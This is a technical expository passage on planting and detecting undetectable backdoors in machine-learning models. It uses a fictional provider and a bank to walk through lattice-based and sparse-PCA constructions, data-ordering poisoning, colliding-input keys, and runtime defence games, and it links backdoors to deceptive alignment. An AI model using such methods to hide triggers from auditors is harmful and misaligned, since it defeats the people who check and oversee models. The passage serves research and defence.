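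4. Bruna and her co-authors proved that an efficient CLWE solver would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating short vectors in every lattice, including the hardest ones. Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan later reduced LWE directly to CLWE, which removes the need for a quantum computer in the argument.

The auditor in this proof may also see the training data and the random numbers, because the $g_i$ and $b_i$ are the random numbers. If the agreed code had to compute them from a short seed with a fixed generator, Snoogle would have almost no chance of finding a seed that gave layered weights. This is one reason to care how the client supplies or certifies randomness. An auditor with unlimited computing power could also search for the hidden direction. For a related class of networks, Bogdanov and colleagues have since built a first-layer backdoor that withstands even an auditor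 with unlimited computing power.

The key's length affects how visible the attack is and how hard it is to detect. *Constructive Approximation* discusses this for CLWE with an error size of 0.001.

*Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that, if LWE is as hard as cryptographers believe, solving it in dimension $d$ takes at least about $d^{\|k\|^{2-4\delta}}$ steps for any fixed $\delta > 0$, within a certain range of parameters. Polynomial regression, a straightforward method, takes $d^{O(\|k\|^2)}$ steps. A shorter key changes the application less but makes the auditor's job easier.

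Snoogle can also confine the key to a few of the $D$ input values. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that $D^{1/c}$ values are enough for any whole number $c$, with a key of length $2D^{1/(2c)}$. For $D = 10{,}000$ and $c = 2$, the key uses 100 values and has length 20. With $c = 4$ it uses only 10 values, but the auditor's lattice problem then has about 10 dimensions, far too few for real security. The theorem describes what happens as $D$ grows, so it does not guarantee that a particular small key is safe.

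Lattice problems also underlie the encryption that standards bodies have chosen to resist quantum computers. In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that researchers had scrutinised lattice assumptions extensively during standardisation, and that breaking them would have consequences across computing. *Information Loss Is All You Need* still built pseudorandomness on worst-case lattice problems in November 2026. But cryptographers' continued reliance on an assumption is only modest evidence for it, and the reports of AI systems finding weaknesses in current encryption are a reason to put less weight on past failures to break lattice assumptions.

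### The ReLU version and sparse PCA

Goldwasser and colleagues also backdoor a network of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The honest network again has random normal weights $g_i$. It answers "approve" if the average of $\max(0, \langle g_i, x\rangle)$ exceeds a threshold chosen during training. Snoogle draws the weights from

$$g_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\; I + \theta\, v v^{\mathsf T}),$$

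where $v$ is a secret direction of length 1 with few nonzero entries. The weights have variance $1 + \theta$ along $v$ and 1 in every direction at right angles to it. To activate an input, Snoogle adds a multiple $c\,v$, which makes the sums $\langle g_i, x\rangle$ vary more and so raises the average. This works in one direction only, turning refusals into approvals.

A normal variable with standard deviation $s$ has an average positive part of $s/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4s$. The network's average for an input of length 1 is therefore about 0.40. With $\theta = 1$, $c = 2$ and an input at right angles to $v$, the variance rises to $1 + 4 \times 2 = 9$, so the average triples to 1.20.

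This network is artificial. By the same arithmetic, the honest average with many units is about 0.4 times the length of the input, so the network hardly distinguishes between inputs of equal length. An outsider could also triple every number in the application, which moves it just as far as Snoogle's change and gives the same 1.20, so the key's only advantage is that it changes fewer entries.

Detecting the backdoor means solving sparse principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions in which data vary most. If there are as many weight vectors as input values, chance alone produces directions with a measured variance of nearly 4, so a true variance of 2 does not stand out. A search through all sparse directions could find $v$, but would take too long.

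The evidence that no efficient method exists comes from the planted clique conjecture. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair among a million people are friends, and then someone picks a group and makes all its members friends with each other. The conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can detect this if the group is much smaller than $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 1{,}000$.

Two papers from May 2026, one by Choudhary and colleagues and one by Eggen and colleagues, still assume on this basis that sparse PCA is hard. Unlike CLWE, sparse PCA has no known link to the worst cases of a lattice problem. Both papers note that the assumption gives a weaker kind of undetectability, in which the auditor's advantage tends to zero as the network grows but need not be negligible. Choudhary and colleagues explain that known algorithms for sparse PCA rule out a negligible bound.

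The ReLU backdoor therefore does not meet the definition in the previous section. This matters when clients compare models, because an auditor with an advantage of 0.05 on each model could tell an honest provider from a dishonest one fairly reliably using about $1/0.05^2 = 400$ independently generated models.

### One activated input gives the key away

In both constructions, the alteration is easy to copy. In the Fourier version, a customer who buys an altered application can subtract the original from it to get $k$, then add $k$ to anyone else's application. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge this, and their signature backdoor avoids the problem but is visible to a white-box auditor.

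The bank also benefits if it gets hold of both versions, because it can then detect a backdoor that was undetectable before. It can compute $\langle g_i, k\rangle$ for every unit and check whether the results cluster around half-integers. For an honestly sampled weight vector, the result falls within 0.1 of a half-integer about a fifth of the time, so the chance that this happens for all 1,200 honest vectors is $0.2^{1200}$.

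Both constructions also need a first layer that stays random. In most networks, training starts from random weights and then changes all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor planted in the starting weights could survive training.

### Attempts on real models in 2026

*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) implements the Fourier version with standard Python libraries. The main test used 64 input values, a key with 10 nonzero entries and 1,200 hidden units. The backdoored model was right 68.8 per cent of the time and a clean one 68.4 per cent. Adding the key at first flipped only 87 per cent of decisions, because the code allowed projections to lie up to 0.1 from a half-integer. Tightening this limit to 0.001 raised the rate to at least 99.8 per cent.

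A random fake key flipped about 49 per cent, as we would expect, since a shift of that size scrambles the features. An outsider who can query the model and change an application as much as Snoogle does would therefore need only about two random tries. Bogdanov and colleagues also note that someone without the key can efficiently outperform its holder in this construction.

None of six statistical tests distinguished the backdoored model from a clean one, and the results did not get worse as the researchers made the key less sparse. They also compared two clean models, which passed as well, and took this as a check that the tests were powerful enough. I don't think it is, because two clean models come from the same distribution. Comparing them can reveal false alarms but not whether the tests would catch a backdoor.

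Collins and colleagues say that they did not test the hardness of CLWE, and that their dimensions, up to 128 inputs and 40 key entries, have no established cryptographic meaning. Their work shows that the attack is easy to program, but the claim that it is undetectable still depends on the 2022 proof.

Choudhary and colleagues took the sparse PCA idea to trained image classifiers, though their attacker edits the finished weights and so does more than choose random numbers. For each unit it alters in the final layers, the attacker replaces the weight vector $w$ with

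$$\tilde w = w + \eta + \xi s ,$$

where $\eta$ is random noise in every entry, $s$ is a secret sparse direction and $\xi$ is a single random number. The reference model has $w + \eta$. Subtracting $w$, which the auditor may know, and rescaling leaves exactly the sparse PCA problem, with $\theta$ equal to the variance of $\xi$ divided by that of each noise entry. The attacker also computes a faint pattern that, when added to a photograph, pushes the network's internal values along $s$. Each altered layer passes the signal on to a new secret direction in the next, and the last layer turns it into the attacker's chosen answer.

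On traffic signs, the pattern worked 61 to 75 per cent of the time on average, depending on the network, compared with over 93 per cent on the small photographs. Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12. The proof of undetectability holds only relative to the noisy reference and under the sparse PCA assumption.

In the experiments, the noisy reference kept almost all of the original's accuracy, so the drop in accuracy described earlier would often reveal the backdoored model. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when the layers are large enough. I'm also unsure about the step from one layer to several. Each secret direction depends on the random numbers used in the previous layer. According to the proof sketch, an auditor would find those numbers hard to recover, but they could still give the auditor useful information.

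Eggen and colleagues derive the secret direction from the network's internal values instead of choosing it at random. They find the direction that best separates these values for two classes and keep only its largest entries. They then transform a layer near the output so that its weights vary more along that direction, and compute a change to the input that pushes the internal values the same way.

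In one test on blood cell images, this change made the clean network mistake one cell type for another 19 per cent of the time, and the backdoored network 96 per cent. In another test, the change made the clean network mistake cars for trucks 91 per cent of the time, so the backdoor added only four percentage points. Overall accuracy often barely changed, but it fell by as much as nine points on images of tissue.

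Undetectability here is a conjecture supported by tests. The sparse PCA proof doesn't apply, because trained weights are not independent, normally distributed numbers and an auditor can estimate a direction that isn't random. Eggen and colleagues argue that trained weights already vary unusually along many directions, so one more such direction would not look suspicious. They also assume that the auditor can't train clean models for comparison. This assumption is reasonable for a bank with no expertise, but a regulator might well be able to train them.

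### Choosing the order of the data

Most training algorithms also use random numbers to decide the order in which they process the records. A training set of 50,000 images has $50{,}000!$ possible orders, so whoever picks the order for a single pass chooses about 708,000 bits.

The order matters because each batch changes the weights from which the next batch starts. If $\theta_1$ is the starting point, $\eta$ now stands for the step size, and $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the losses on two batches, then after both steps the weights are approximately

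$$\theta_3 \approx \theta_1 - \eta\,(\nabla L_1 + \nabla L_2) + \eta^2\, \nabla^2 L_2\, \nabla L_1 ,$$

with all derivatives taken at $\theta_1$. Swapping the batches leaves the first two terms alone and changes the last. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues exploited this to sabotage training. By rearranging records according to how badly a model handled them, they cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 90 per cent to about 30.

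To plant a backdoor, an attacker first works out how a batch of poisoned images would change the model's weights. The attacker then searches the real data for unaltered images that would together change the weights in nearly the same way, and trains the model on those instead. The model learns to respond to a trigger that never appears in its training data. The trigger worked 91 per cent of the time on average when the attacker could see the model during training, compared with 99 per cent for ordinary poisoning. It worked 68 per cent of the time when the attacker couldn't see the model and used a stand-in trained on the same batches. Results varied widely between runs.

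Shumailov and colleagues call their attacks very stealthy because every record is genuine. This would defeat an auditor who inspects only the data, but they do not prove that the order of the records looks random or that the finished model looks honestly trained. The definition of undetectability would apply here without change, since an honest order is a uniformly random one. A proof would need a way to choose orders that plant a backdoor and that no efficient auditor can distinguish from random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues found a way to do this for the weights of a random first layer.

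## How much power the secret key gives

A secret key is useful to Snoogle only if it lets Snoogle do something that others can't do without it. The backdoor for random Fourier features fails this test, because an outsider can flip a decision in about two random tries. Bogdanov and colleagues credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing that an outsider can do better than the key holder.

The outsider can do better because much smaller shifts are enough. Shifting an input by a random vector of length $L$ leaves a correlation of $e^{-2\pi^2 L^2}$ between a feature's old and new values. At $L = 0.5$ the correlation is only 0.007, so the shift already scrambles the features. A key with 100 nonzero entries has length 20 and moves the input 40 times as far. The key's remaining advantage is that it works on the first try.

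The 2022 definition of a backdoor requires the key to work and the model to look honestly trained, but it doesn't limit what people without the key can do. Non-replicability doesn't set such a limit either, because it only compares two people without the key, one of whom has seen activated inputs.

### Colliding inputs and backdoor strength

Bogdanov and colleagues propose a measure of the key's power and a backdoor that scores well on it. Their backdoor doesn't flip decisions. It produces pairs of different inputs to which the model responds almost identically. Two distinct inputs $x$ and $x'$ are $\delta$-colliding if

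$$\|M(x') - M(x)\| \le \delta .$$

Colliding inputs exploit a model that isn't sensitive enough to changes in its input, whereas the adversarial examples in earlier sections exploit one so sensitive that a small change alters its answer. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed that this insensitivity is common in honestly trained networks. For almost any image in two standard collections, they could change the content that determines its class without changing the network's hidden activations. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) found that defences against attacks on oversensitive models make models more vulnerable to attacks on insensitivity. They made small changes that altered what people saw in an image but provably could not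 change the models' answers.

Suppose the bank uses a model that turns each application into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and reviews an approved application again only if its embedding changes. A customer who had an altered version of the application with the same embedding could switch to it after approval without triggering a review.

The strength of a backdoor with key $k$ is

$$\mathrm{bs}(M;k) = \frac{\min_{\mathrm{Adv}} \|M(x')-M(x)\|}{\max_{x}\|M(x+k)-M(x)\|} .$$

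The numerator is the smallest output distance that any efficient adversary can achieve, given the full description of the model. The denominator is the largest distance the key holder has to accept on any input. A strength of 1,000 means the key holder's worst collision is 1,000 times closer than an outsider's best. At 1 or below, the key adds nothing. The definition is limited to efficient adversaries because one with unlimited computation could search for $k$ and do as well as the key holder.

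Taken literally, the formula has a flaw. For any one model, there is a short program that simply contains $k$ and prints a colliding pair. The formal definition avoids this by making the model random, and requires three things:

1. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, with all weights visible, tends to 0 as the input size $n$ grows.
2. For every input, the key gives a different input of similar size whose output is within $\delta_0$.
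3. An efficient adversary who sees the backdoored model has only a negligible chance of finding any pair within $\delta_1$.

The strength is then $\delta_1/\delta_0$. Goldwasser and colleagues avoided an absolute requirement like the third one because honest models may contain adversarial examples that anyone can find. Bogdanov and colleagues can impose such a requirement because they restrict the kind of network.

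### Which networks the theorem covers

The model must have the form $M(x) = g(Ax)$. The first layer $A$ is a matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$. Its entries are independent normal random numbers, and training never changes them. Multiplying by $A$ is a reasonable way to compress data, because it roughly preserves the distances between any modest number of points chosen in advance.

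The remaining layers, $g$, must be bi-Lipschitz, which means that for some positive $\alpha$ and $\beta$,

$$\alpha\|u-v\| \le \|g(u)-g(v)\| \le \beta\|u-v\| .$$

The ratio $\beta/\alpha$ is called the distortion. If it is moderate, any collision in $M$ must come from a near-collision in $A$. This condition excludes ordinary ReLUs and any later layer that is narrower than the one before it. It also excludes the loan classifier, because with only two possible answers, any two refused applications collide perfectly, and everyone can find such a pair. To meet the condition, Snoogle would have to sell the bank an embedding model instead of a classifier.

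Inputs must be lists of whole numbers within a fixed range, such as pixel values. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) explains why both conditions are necessary. Because $A$ has more columns than rows, an outsider can use simple algebra to find a nonzero $v$ with $Av = 0$, and adding $v$ to an input leaves the output unchanged. If inputs could be fractions, the outsider could shrink $v$ to fit any range. If they could be whole numbers of any size, the outsider could scale $v$ up until rounding its entries to whole numbers hardly mattered.

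### Choosing the key before the weights

Snoogle wants a key $k$ whose entries are all 1 or −1 and for which $Ak$ is almost zero. If $A$ had a single row, this would mean splitting $n$ random numbers into two groups with nearly equal sums. With $m$ rows, the same split has to balance $m$ lists at once. That is hard for lists somebody else has written, so Snoogle chooses the split first and writes the lists to fit:

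1. Pick $k$ at random from the $2^n$ possibilities.
2. For each row, draw a tiny target $c_i$ from a normal distribution with variance $n$, restricted to values between $-\tau\sqrt n$ and $\tau\sqrt n$.
3. Draw an ordinary random row $a$ and correct it to
$$a_i = a + \frac{c_i - \langle a,k\rangle}{n}\,k .$$

Since $\langle k,k\rangle = n$, the corrected row satisfies $\langle a_i,k\rangle = c_i$. For example, if $a = (0.5, -1.2, 0.3, 0.8)$, $k = (1, 1, -1, 1)$ and the target is 0, then $\langle a,k\rangle = -0.2$ and the corrected row is $(0.55, -1.15, 0.25, 0.85)$. In a row of 10,000 weights, the correction typically changes each weight by about 0.01.

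Snoogle could instead redraw each row until it fit, which would give the same distribution, but for the values of $\tau$ used below this would take about $2^{100}$ draws per row. Snoogle does the rest of the training honestly. To activate an input $x$, Snoogle adds the key $k$ to it, and $A(x+k) = Ax + Ak \approx Ax$.

### Why the weights look random

Let $N(A)$ be the number of vectors $v$ with entries 1 and −1 for which every entry of $Av$ lies between $-\tau\sqrt n$ and $\tau\sqrt n$. Each of these could have been the key. A matrix with many of them can therefore arise in many ways, and Snoogle's procedure produces it too often. If $\rho_0$ is the honest density and $\rho_1$ is Snoogle's, then

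$$\rho_1(A) = \rho_0(A)\,\frac{N(A)}{\mathbb{E}[N]} ,$$

where the average is over honest matrices. A matrix with twice the average number of solutions comes up twice as often as it should. If every matrix had the same number, the two distributions would be identical, so the proof has to show that $N$ varies little.

If a standard normal number lies between $-\tau$ and $\tau$ with probability $q$, then each $v$ succeeds with probability $q^m$, so $\mathbb{E}[N] = 2^n q^m$. When $n = 10{,}000$, $m = 100$, and $\tau$ is chosen so that $q = 2 \cdot 2^{-100}$, an honest matrix has on average $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, potential keys that nobody planted and nobody can find.

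To measure the variation, Bogdanov and colleagues compute $\mathbb{E}[N^2]$, which counts pairs of solutions. Let $\rho = \langle v,w\rangle/n$ be the overlap between two vectors. If it is 0, they succeed independently. Otherwise the success of one makes the other more likely, by a factor of at most $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ for each row. For random pairs, $\rho$ is approximately normal with variance $1/n$, so

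$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[N^2]}{\mathbb{E}[N]^2} \;\lesssim\; \mathbb{E}\big[(1-\rho^2)^{-m/2}\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-m/n}} \;\approx\; 1 + \frac{m}{2n} .$$

In the example, this is 1.005. The approximation fails for nearly identical vectors. The full proof treats those separately and shows that they are too rare to matter, though this loses a logarithmic factor. Most of the variation comes from pairs of almost unrelated vectors, because there are so many of them.

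The last step uses another measure of the difference between distributions, the Rényi divergence $D_2$. When two densities differ by a factor proportional to $N$, it has a simple form, and it bounds the total variation distance:

$$D_2 = \ln\frac{\mathbb{E}[N^2]}{\mathbb{E}[N]^2}, \qquad d_{\mathrm{TV}} \le \sqrt{D_2/2} .$$

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the result is $\sqrt{m/n}$, which is 0.1 in the example. Both providers then train the later layers in the same way, which cannot increase the distance. If an auditor with unlimited computing power examined one model that was equally likely to be honest or backdoored, they would guess right at most about 55 per cent of the time.

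### How much stronger the key holder is

The entries of $Ak$ are at most about $\sqrt n\,2^{-n/m}$, so Snoogle's outputs differ by at most about $\beta\sqrt{nm}\,2^{-n/m}$. The hardness assumption says, roughly, that an outsider can't find a bounded whole-number vector, other than zero, that makes every entry of $Av$ much smaller than 1. The outsider's outputs therefore differ by at least about $\alpha$. Dividing gives

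$$\frac{\delta_1}{\delta_0} \approx \frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\beta} .$$

For $n = 10{,}000$ and $m = 100$, this is $2^{100}/1{,}000$, or about $10^{27}$, divided by the distortion.

The distortion can remove much of that strength. The proof allows leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative numbers by a small slope instead of setting them to 0. With the usual slope of 0.01, each layer can multiply the distortion by 100. Even if the weights add no distortion, the guaranteed strength falls to about ten million with ten layers and below 1 with 14. Rounding also matters, since the proof assumes that the weights can have as many digits as necessary. If Snoogle stores them as ordinary 32-bit numbers, rounding errors make the entries of $Ak$ about $10^{-6}$ instead of $10^{-28}$. That is still millions of times smaller than the value of about 10 that the best known efficient method reaches.

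The evidence that outsiders can't do much better comes from lattices. Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2025), in *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices*, show how an algorithm that balances random lists could find short vectors in any lattice:

1. Write the lattice's basis vectors as the columns of a matrix $G$. Draw a matrix $U$ of normal random numbers with enough spread to blur the grid. The fractional part of $G^{-1}U$ then looks uniformly random, whatever the lattice.
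2. Give this random matrix to the algorithm. It returns a $v$ with entries 1 and −1 that the matrix sends to a very small vector $e$.
3. Then $G^{-1}Uv - e$ consists of whole numbers, so $Uv - Ge$ is a lattice point. It is shorter than the basis vectors the process started with, because $e$ is so small.

This sketch uses uniform random numbers, but the full proof also covers normally distributed ones. In 2025, Bogdanov and colleagues extended the result to larger whole numbers.

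These results concern honest matrices, whereas the outsider has Snoogle's. A total variation distance of 0.1 isn't small enough to bridge the gap, because it would allow the outsider to succeed on one backdoored model in ten. The Rényi divergence gives a better bound:

$$\Pr[\text{success on an honest } A] \ge \frac{\Pr[\text{success on a backdoored } A]^2}{e^{D_2}} .$$

An outsider who succeeded on 1 per cent of backdoored models would also succeed on about one honest model in 10,000, which contradicts the assumption.

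Recent findings about lattices seem to support this assumption. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed a quantum algorithm that attacks some lattices with extra algebraic structure much faster than earlier methods when the keys are very large. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, reports no improved attack on mainstream cryptosystems that use unstructured lattices, and reports that other findings strengthen the theoretical basis of these systems. The argument above uses arbitrary lattices, so it doesn't depend on the extra structure. If the assumption failed, the key would lose its value, but the bound on detection would still hold, because an auditor who learned to find collisions would find them in honest models too.

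### What "statistically undetectable" allows

The detection bound of $\sqrt{m/n}$ shrinks as inputs grow, but it is not negligible. Bogdanov and colleagues also give a simple test that nearly reaches it, which adds up the squares of all the first-layer weights. The total averages $mn$ in an honest model and about $mn - m$ in a backdoored one, because Snoogle's correction removes almost all the variation along one direction in each row.

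In the example, the averages are 1,000,000 and 999,900, with a standard deviation of about 1,414. An auditor who sees one model and picks the closer average is right about 51.4 per cent of the time. With 2,000 independently generated models from the same provider, the auditor could average the totals and be right about 94 per cent of the time. The test works against this method of planting a key, but a better method might evade it.

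Like the ReLU backdoor, this one therefore doesn't meet the 2022 definition of undetectability. The random Fourier features backdoor does, but only against efficient auditors and under a hardness assumption. Neither guarantee implies the other. A client with one model may prefer the Fourier backdoor because a future algorithm might expose it. A regulator with thousands of models has a better chance of detecting this one.

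### Tests on clothing images

Bogdanov and colleagues tried the backdoor on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. They trained an embedding model with a frozen first layer that compresses 784 pixel values to 256 numbers, and added a penalty to keep the distortion of later layers low. A linear classifier applied to the embeddings was right about 89 per cent of the time, compared with at most 84 per cent for purely linear models. The restrictions on the network therefore allow some useful learning.

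They then added a multiple of the key to a picture of an ankle boot. The altered picture's embedding was much closer to the original's than another boot's was. To keep the altered pixels within range, they had to make the pictures greyer, which lowered accuracy to about 86.5 per cent.

The theorem guarantees nothing at this size. The compression ratio is only about 3, so the strength formula gives $2^{3.06}/448$, or about 0.02, even before accounting for distortion. The detection bound is about 0.57. Snoogle can get much closer collisions by choosing a smaller $\tau$, but honest matrices then almost never contain a vector that works as well. An auditor with unlimited time could therefore detect the backdoor by searching for such a vector.

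In a second experiment, with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 rows, the planted key gave results 200 to 400 million times smaller than the best result from three other methods. A standard test of normality found nothing suspicious in the rows of one backdoored matrix. That is weak evidence, because the test looks at each row separately and the trace lies in a direction that all rows share. Snoogle can't make $\tau$ arbitrarily small, because LLL, a classic algorithm for finding short lattice vectors, recovers the planted key if it stands out too much. Bogdanov and colleagues think that between these limits the backdoor may still be undetectable to efficient auditors, but they don't prove this.

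### Proving who trained a model

An honest company could use the same key to show that a model is its own. It reveals $k$, and anyone can check the claim by running the model on $k$ and on an input of all zeros to see whether the outputs are almost equal. Under the hardness assumption, nobody else can efficiently produce a vector that passes this check, even with all the weights. Ngo and colleagues also use backdoors to authenticate users and trace leaked copies, but their signature-based watermarks are proven secure only against people who can query the model but not inspect it.

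However, $k$ identifies only whoever generated the first layer. Another company could copy that layer and train its own later layers on top, and the resulting model would pass the first company's check. The theorem also doesn't cover a thief who changes the first layer before reselling the model.

The company can reveal $k$ as proof only once, because anyone who has seen it can then make the same claim. Adi and colleagues used commitments to deal with a similar problem. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which let the company convince others that it knows a valid $k$ without revealing it. They expect these proofs to be practical here because the check is simple.

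A malicious provider can't hide the key this way, because it has to submit the altered input itself. As with the Fourier backdoor, subtracting $x$ from $x + k$ reveals the key, so this backdoor is also replicable. The pair of inputs gives the bank strong evidence against Snoogle, because multiplying the first layer by $k$ gives almost zero. Honestly generated first layers have such vectors too, but if the lattice assumption holds, nobody could have found one without planting it.

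## Detecting a trigger when the model is used

An auditor who judges a whole model may face a backdoor that no feasible test can find. It is easier for the bank to check whether each incoming application activates a backdoor, and pass suspicious ones to a member of staff. The bank then doesn't have to search for a trigger, because anyone who wants to use the backdoor has to submit one.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) models this as a game between an attacker, here Snoogle, and a defender, here the bank. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a class of functions that map $n$-bit inputs to yes or no, such as all networks with a certain architecture. The bank knows $\mathcal{F}$, and Snoogle knows the bank's detection method.

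1. Snoogle chooses a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from $\mathcal{F}$.
2. Chance draws the trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal{D}$.
3. Snoogle sees $x^*$ and chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from $\mathcal{F}$ such that
$$\Pr_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}[f^*(x)\ne f(x)]\le\varepsilon \quad\text{but}\quad f^*(x^*)\ne f(x^*).$$
4. A fair coin decides whether the bank receives $f$ with a fresh random input, or $f^*$ with the trigger.
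5. The bank accepts or rejects the input.

The bank should accept in the first case and reject in the second. If Snoogle couldn't find an $f^*$ that meets both conditions, the bank wins the second case automatically. The bank has the full description of the function it received and can draw more inputs from $\mathcal{D}$, but it can label them only with that function. It can win half the time by tossing a coin. The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if a single detection method wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ whatever Snoogle does.

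Unlike the definition of undetectability, this definition does not require an honest training algorithm, because its reference is a single function that Snoogle picks. The game applies to a provider who learns of one customer's ordinary application and then edits the model to change the decision on it.

### Why chance has to pick the trigger

Christiano and colleagues justify the order of the moves with a simple class of functions. For each input $a$, the class contains the function that outputs yes on $a$ and no on every other input. Suppose the inputs are 20 bits long, which gives about a million of them, and all are equally likely. Any two functions in the class differ on exactly two inputs.

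If Snoogle could see the trigger $x^*$ before choosing the original function, it could choose an $f$ that outputs yes only on $x^*$ and an $f^*$ that outputs yes only on some other random input. Whichever way the coin landed, the bank would receive a function that outputs yes on a single random input, together with an unrelated random input, so it could only guess. Snoogle would in effect have removed an existing backdoor instead of planting one. It could do the same if it could choose the trigger itself.

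With the proper order, Snoogle must commit to some $a$ before the trigger $x^*$ is drawn at random. The trigger almost certainly differs from $a$, so $f$ outputs no on it. The only function in the class that outputs yes at $x^*$ is the one whose single yes is there. The bank can therefore reject whenever the output is yes. This fails only if a random draw hits $a$, which has a probability of about one in a million.

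### Predicting the original answer by vote

For a bank with unlimited computing power, the best possible confidence depends almost entirely on $\varepsilon$ and the VC dimension $d$ of the class. It is

$$\max\big(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\big),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The full proof puts the best confidence between $1-15d\varepsilon$ and $1-\tfrac12(d-1)\varepsilon$, as long as these exceed one half.

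The bank achieves the lower figure by predicting what the original function would have answered. It draws a sample of random inputs, labels them with the function it received, and uses a learning method to predict the label of the suspicious input from this sample alone. It repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. If the majority disagrees with the received function's answer, the bank rejects the input.

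A larger sample makes predictions more accurate but is also more likely to include inputs on which $f^*$ differs from $f$. For a class with $d = 1{,}000$ and a backdoor that changes one answer in a million ($\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$), the proof uses samples of about $1/(5\varepsilon) = 200{,}000$ inputs. A method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth then mispredicts a random input with probability at most $1{,}000/200{,}000$, or 0.5 per cent. Each sample has at most a 20 per cent chance of containing an altered answer.

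Voting nearly eliminates the second problem, because the samples are independent. With 2,000 votes, the chance that a quarter or more of the samples contain an altered answer is at most $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005. Voting helps less with ordinary prediction errors, because every vote concerns the same input and some inputs are hard to predict from any sample. The proof allows for false alarms on up to 1 per cent of ordinary inputs and for missing up to 2 per cent of triggers. The bank therefore wins about 98.5 per cent of the time, after labelling 400 million inputs.

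No method could guarantee more than 99.95 per cent here. Snoogle can take 1,000 inputs that the class can label in every possible way, give 999 of them a probability of one in a million each, and put the remaining probability on the last. If $f$ labels the 999 at random and $f^*$ reverses one of those labels, the labels from $f^*$ are also random, so the bank can only guess when it receives one of the 999. This happens about 0.1 per cent of the time, and the bank guesses wrong in half of those cases.

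In the game, half of all inputs are triggers, but a bank would see far fewer. If ten of a million applications were triggers, a false alarm rate of 1 per cent would flag about 10,000 harmless applications. That may be acceptable if staff can review every flagged application, but not if the bank wants to refuse them automatically.

A small $\varepsilon$ limits how many answers Snoogle's backdoor can change, which makes the backdoor easier to catch in this game. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion article from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), puts a neural network's VC dimension at roughly its number of parameters. For a network with a billion parameters, the same guarantee would require an $\varepsilon$ of about $10^{-12}$. ARC adds that such bounds are notoriously weak, and that voting should do better whenever learning does better than the theory predicts.

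Christiano and colleagues also give a method that needs only one draw and no retraining. The bank picks a random function $h$ near the one it received and checks whether the two agree on the suspicious input. Let $|h-f|$ be the fraction of inputs on which $h$ and $f$ differ, and let $P$ be a fixed starting distribution over the class. The bank draws $h$ with probability

$$Q_f(h)\;\propto\; P(h)\,e^{-m|h-f|}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad Q_{f^*}(h)\le e^{2m\varepsilon}\,Q_f(h).$$

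The inequality has the same form as differential privacy, with the whole function in place of one record. If the bank sets $m = 1/\varepsilon$, the factor is $e^2$, or about 7.4. A function drawn near $f^*$ is then at most 7.4 times as likely to get the trigger wrong as one drawn near $f$, even though Snoogle designed $f^*$ around that trigger. With a suitable $P$, the confidence is $1-O(d\varepsilon\log\frac{1}{d\varepsilon})$, slightly lower than with voting.

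### What a bank can do in reasonable time

The prediction method in the theorem takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time method reaches any desired confidence $1-\delta$ whenever $\varepsilon$ is below the inverse of some polynomial in $n$ and $1/\delta$. Every class with an efficient PAC learning algorithm is efficiently defendable, because the bank can use that algorithm to make the predictions.

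A class of functions can be efficiently defendable without being efficiently learnable. One example is a class of $2^n$ functions with completely random answers. No efficient algorithm can learn one of them from examples, but any two differ on about half of all inputs, so Snoogle has no valid $f^*$ to choose and the bank can accept every input. The example becomes less trivial if each function may also have one listed exception. Snoogle can then plant a backdoor, and the bank catches it by checking whether the suspicious input is the exception. Both examples assume that every program can consult a shared table of random answers. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a pseudorandom function could replace the table, but they have no natural example of a class that is efficiently defendable but not efficiently learnable.

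Some classes are not efficiently defendable at all. If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, polynomial-size circuits are such a class. Snoogle takes as $f$ an obfuscated pseudorandom function with a secret key. Once it knows $x^*$, it "punctures" the key, which leaves a key that works everywhere except at $x^*$. To anyone who has only the punctured key, the missing value looks like a coin toss. The backdoored $f^*$ is an obfuscated program that contains the punctured key and, for $x^*$, the opposite of the correct answer. The proof compares $f$ and $f^*$ through an intermediate program:

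1. Replace the key in $f$ with the punctured key and store the correct answer for $x^*$. The program still computes the same function, so obfuscation hides the change.
2. Reverse the stored answer. The correct one looked random to the bank, so the reversed one does too.

The two functions differ on a single input out of $2^n$, and a bank with unlimited time would almost always win. However, the original function is pseudorandom, so it isn't a realistic loan classifier. The theorem rules out a method that protects every circuit, but leaves open whether a method could protect the models people actually train.

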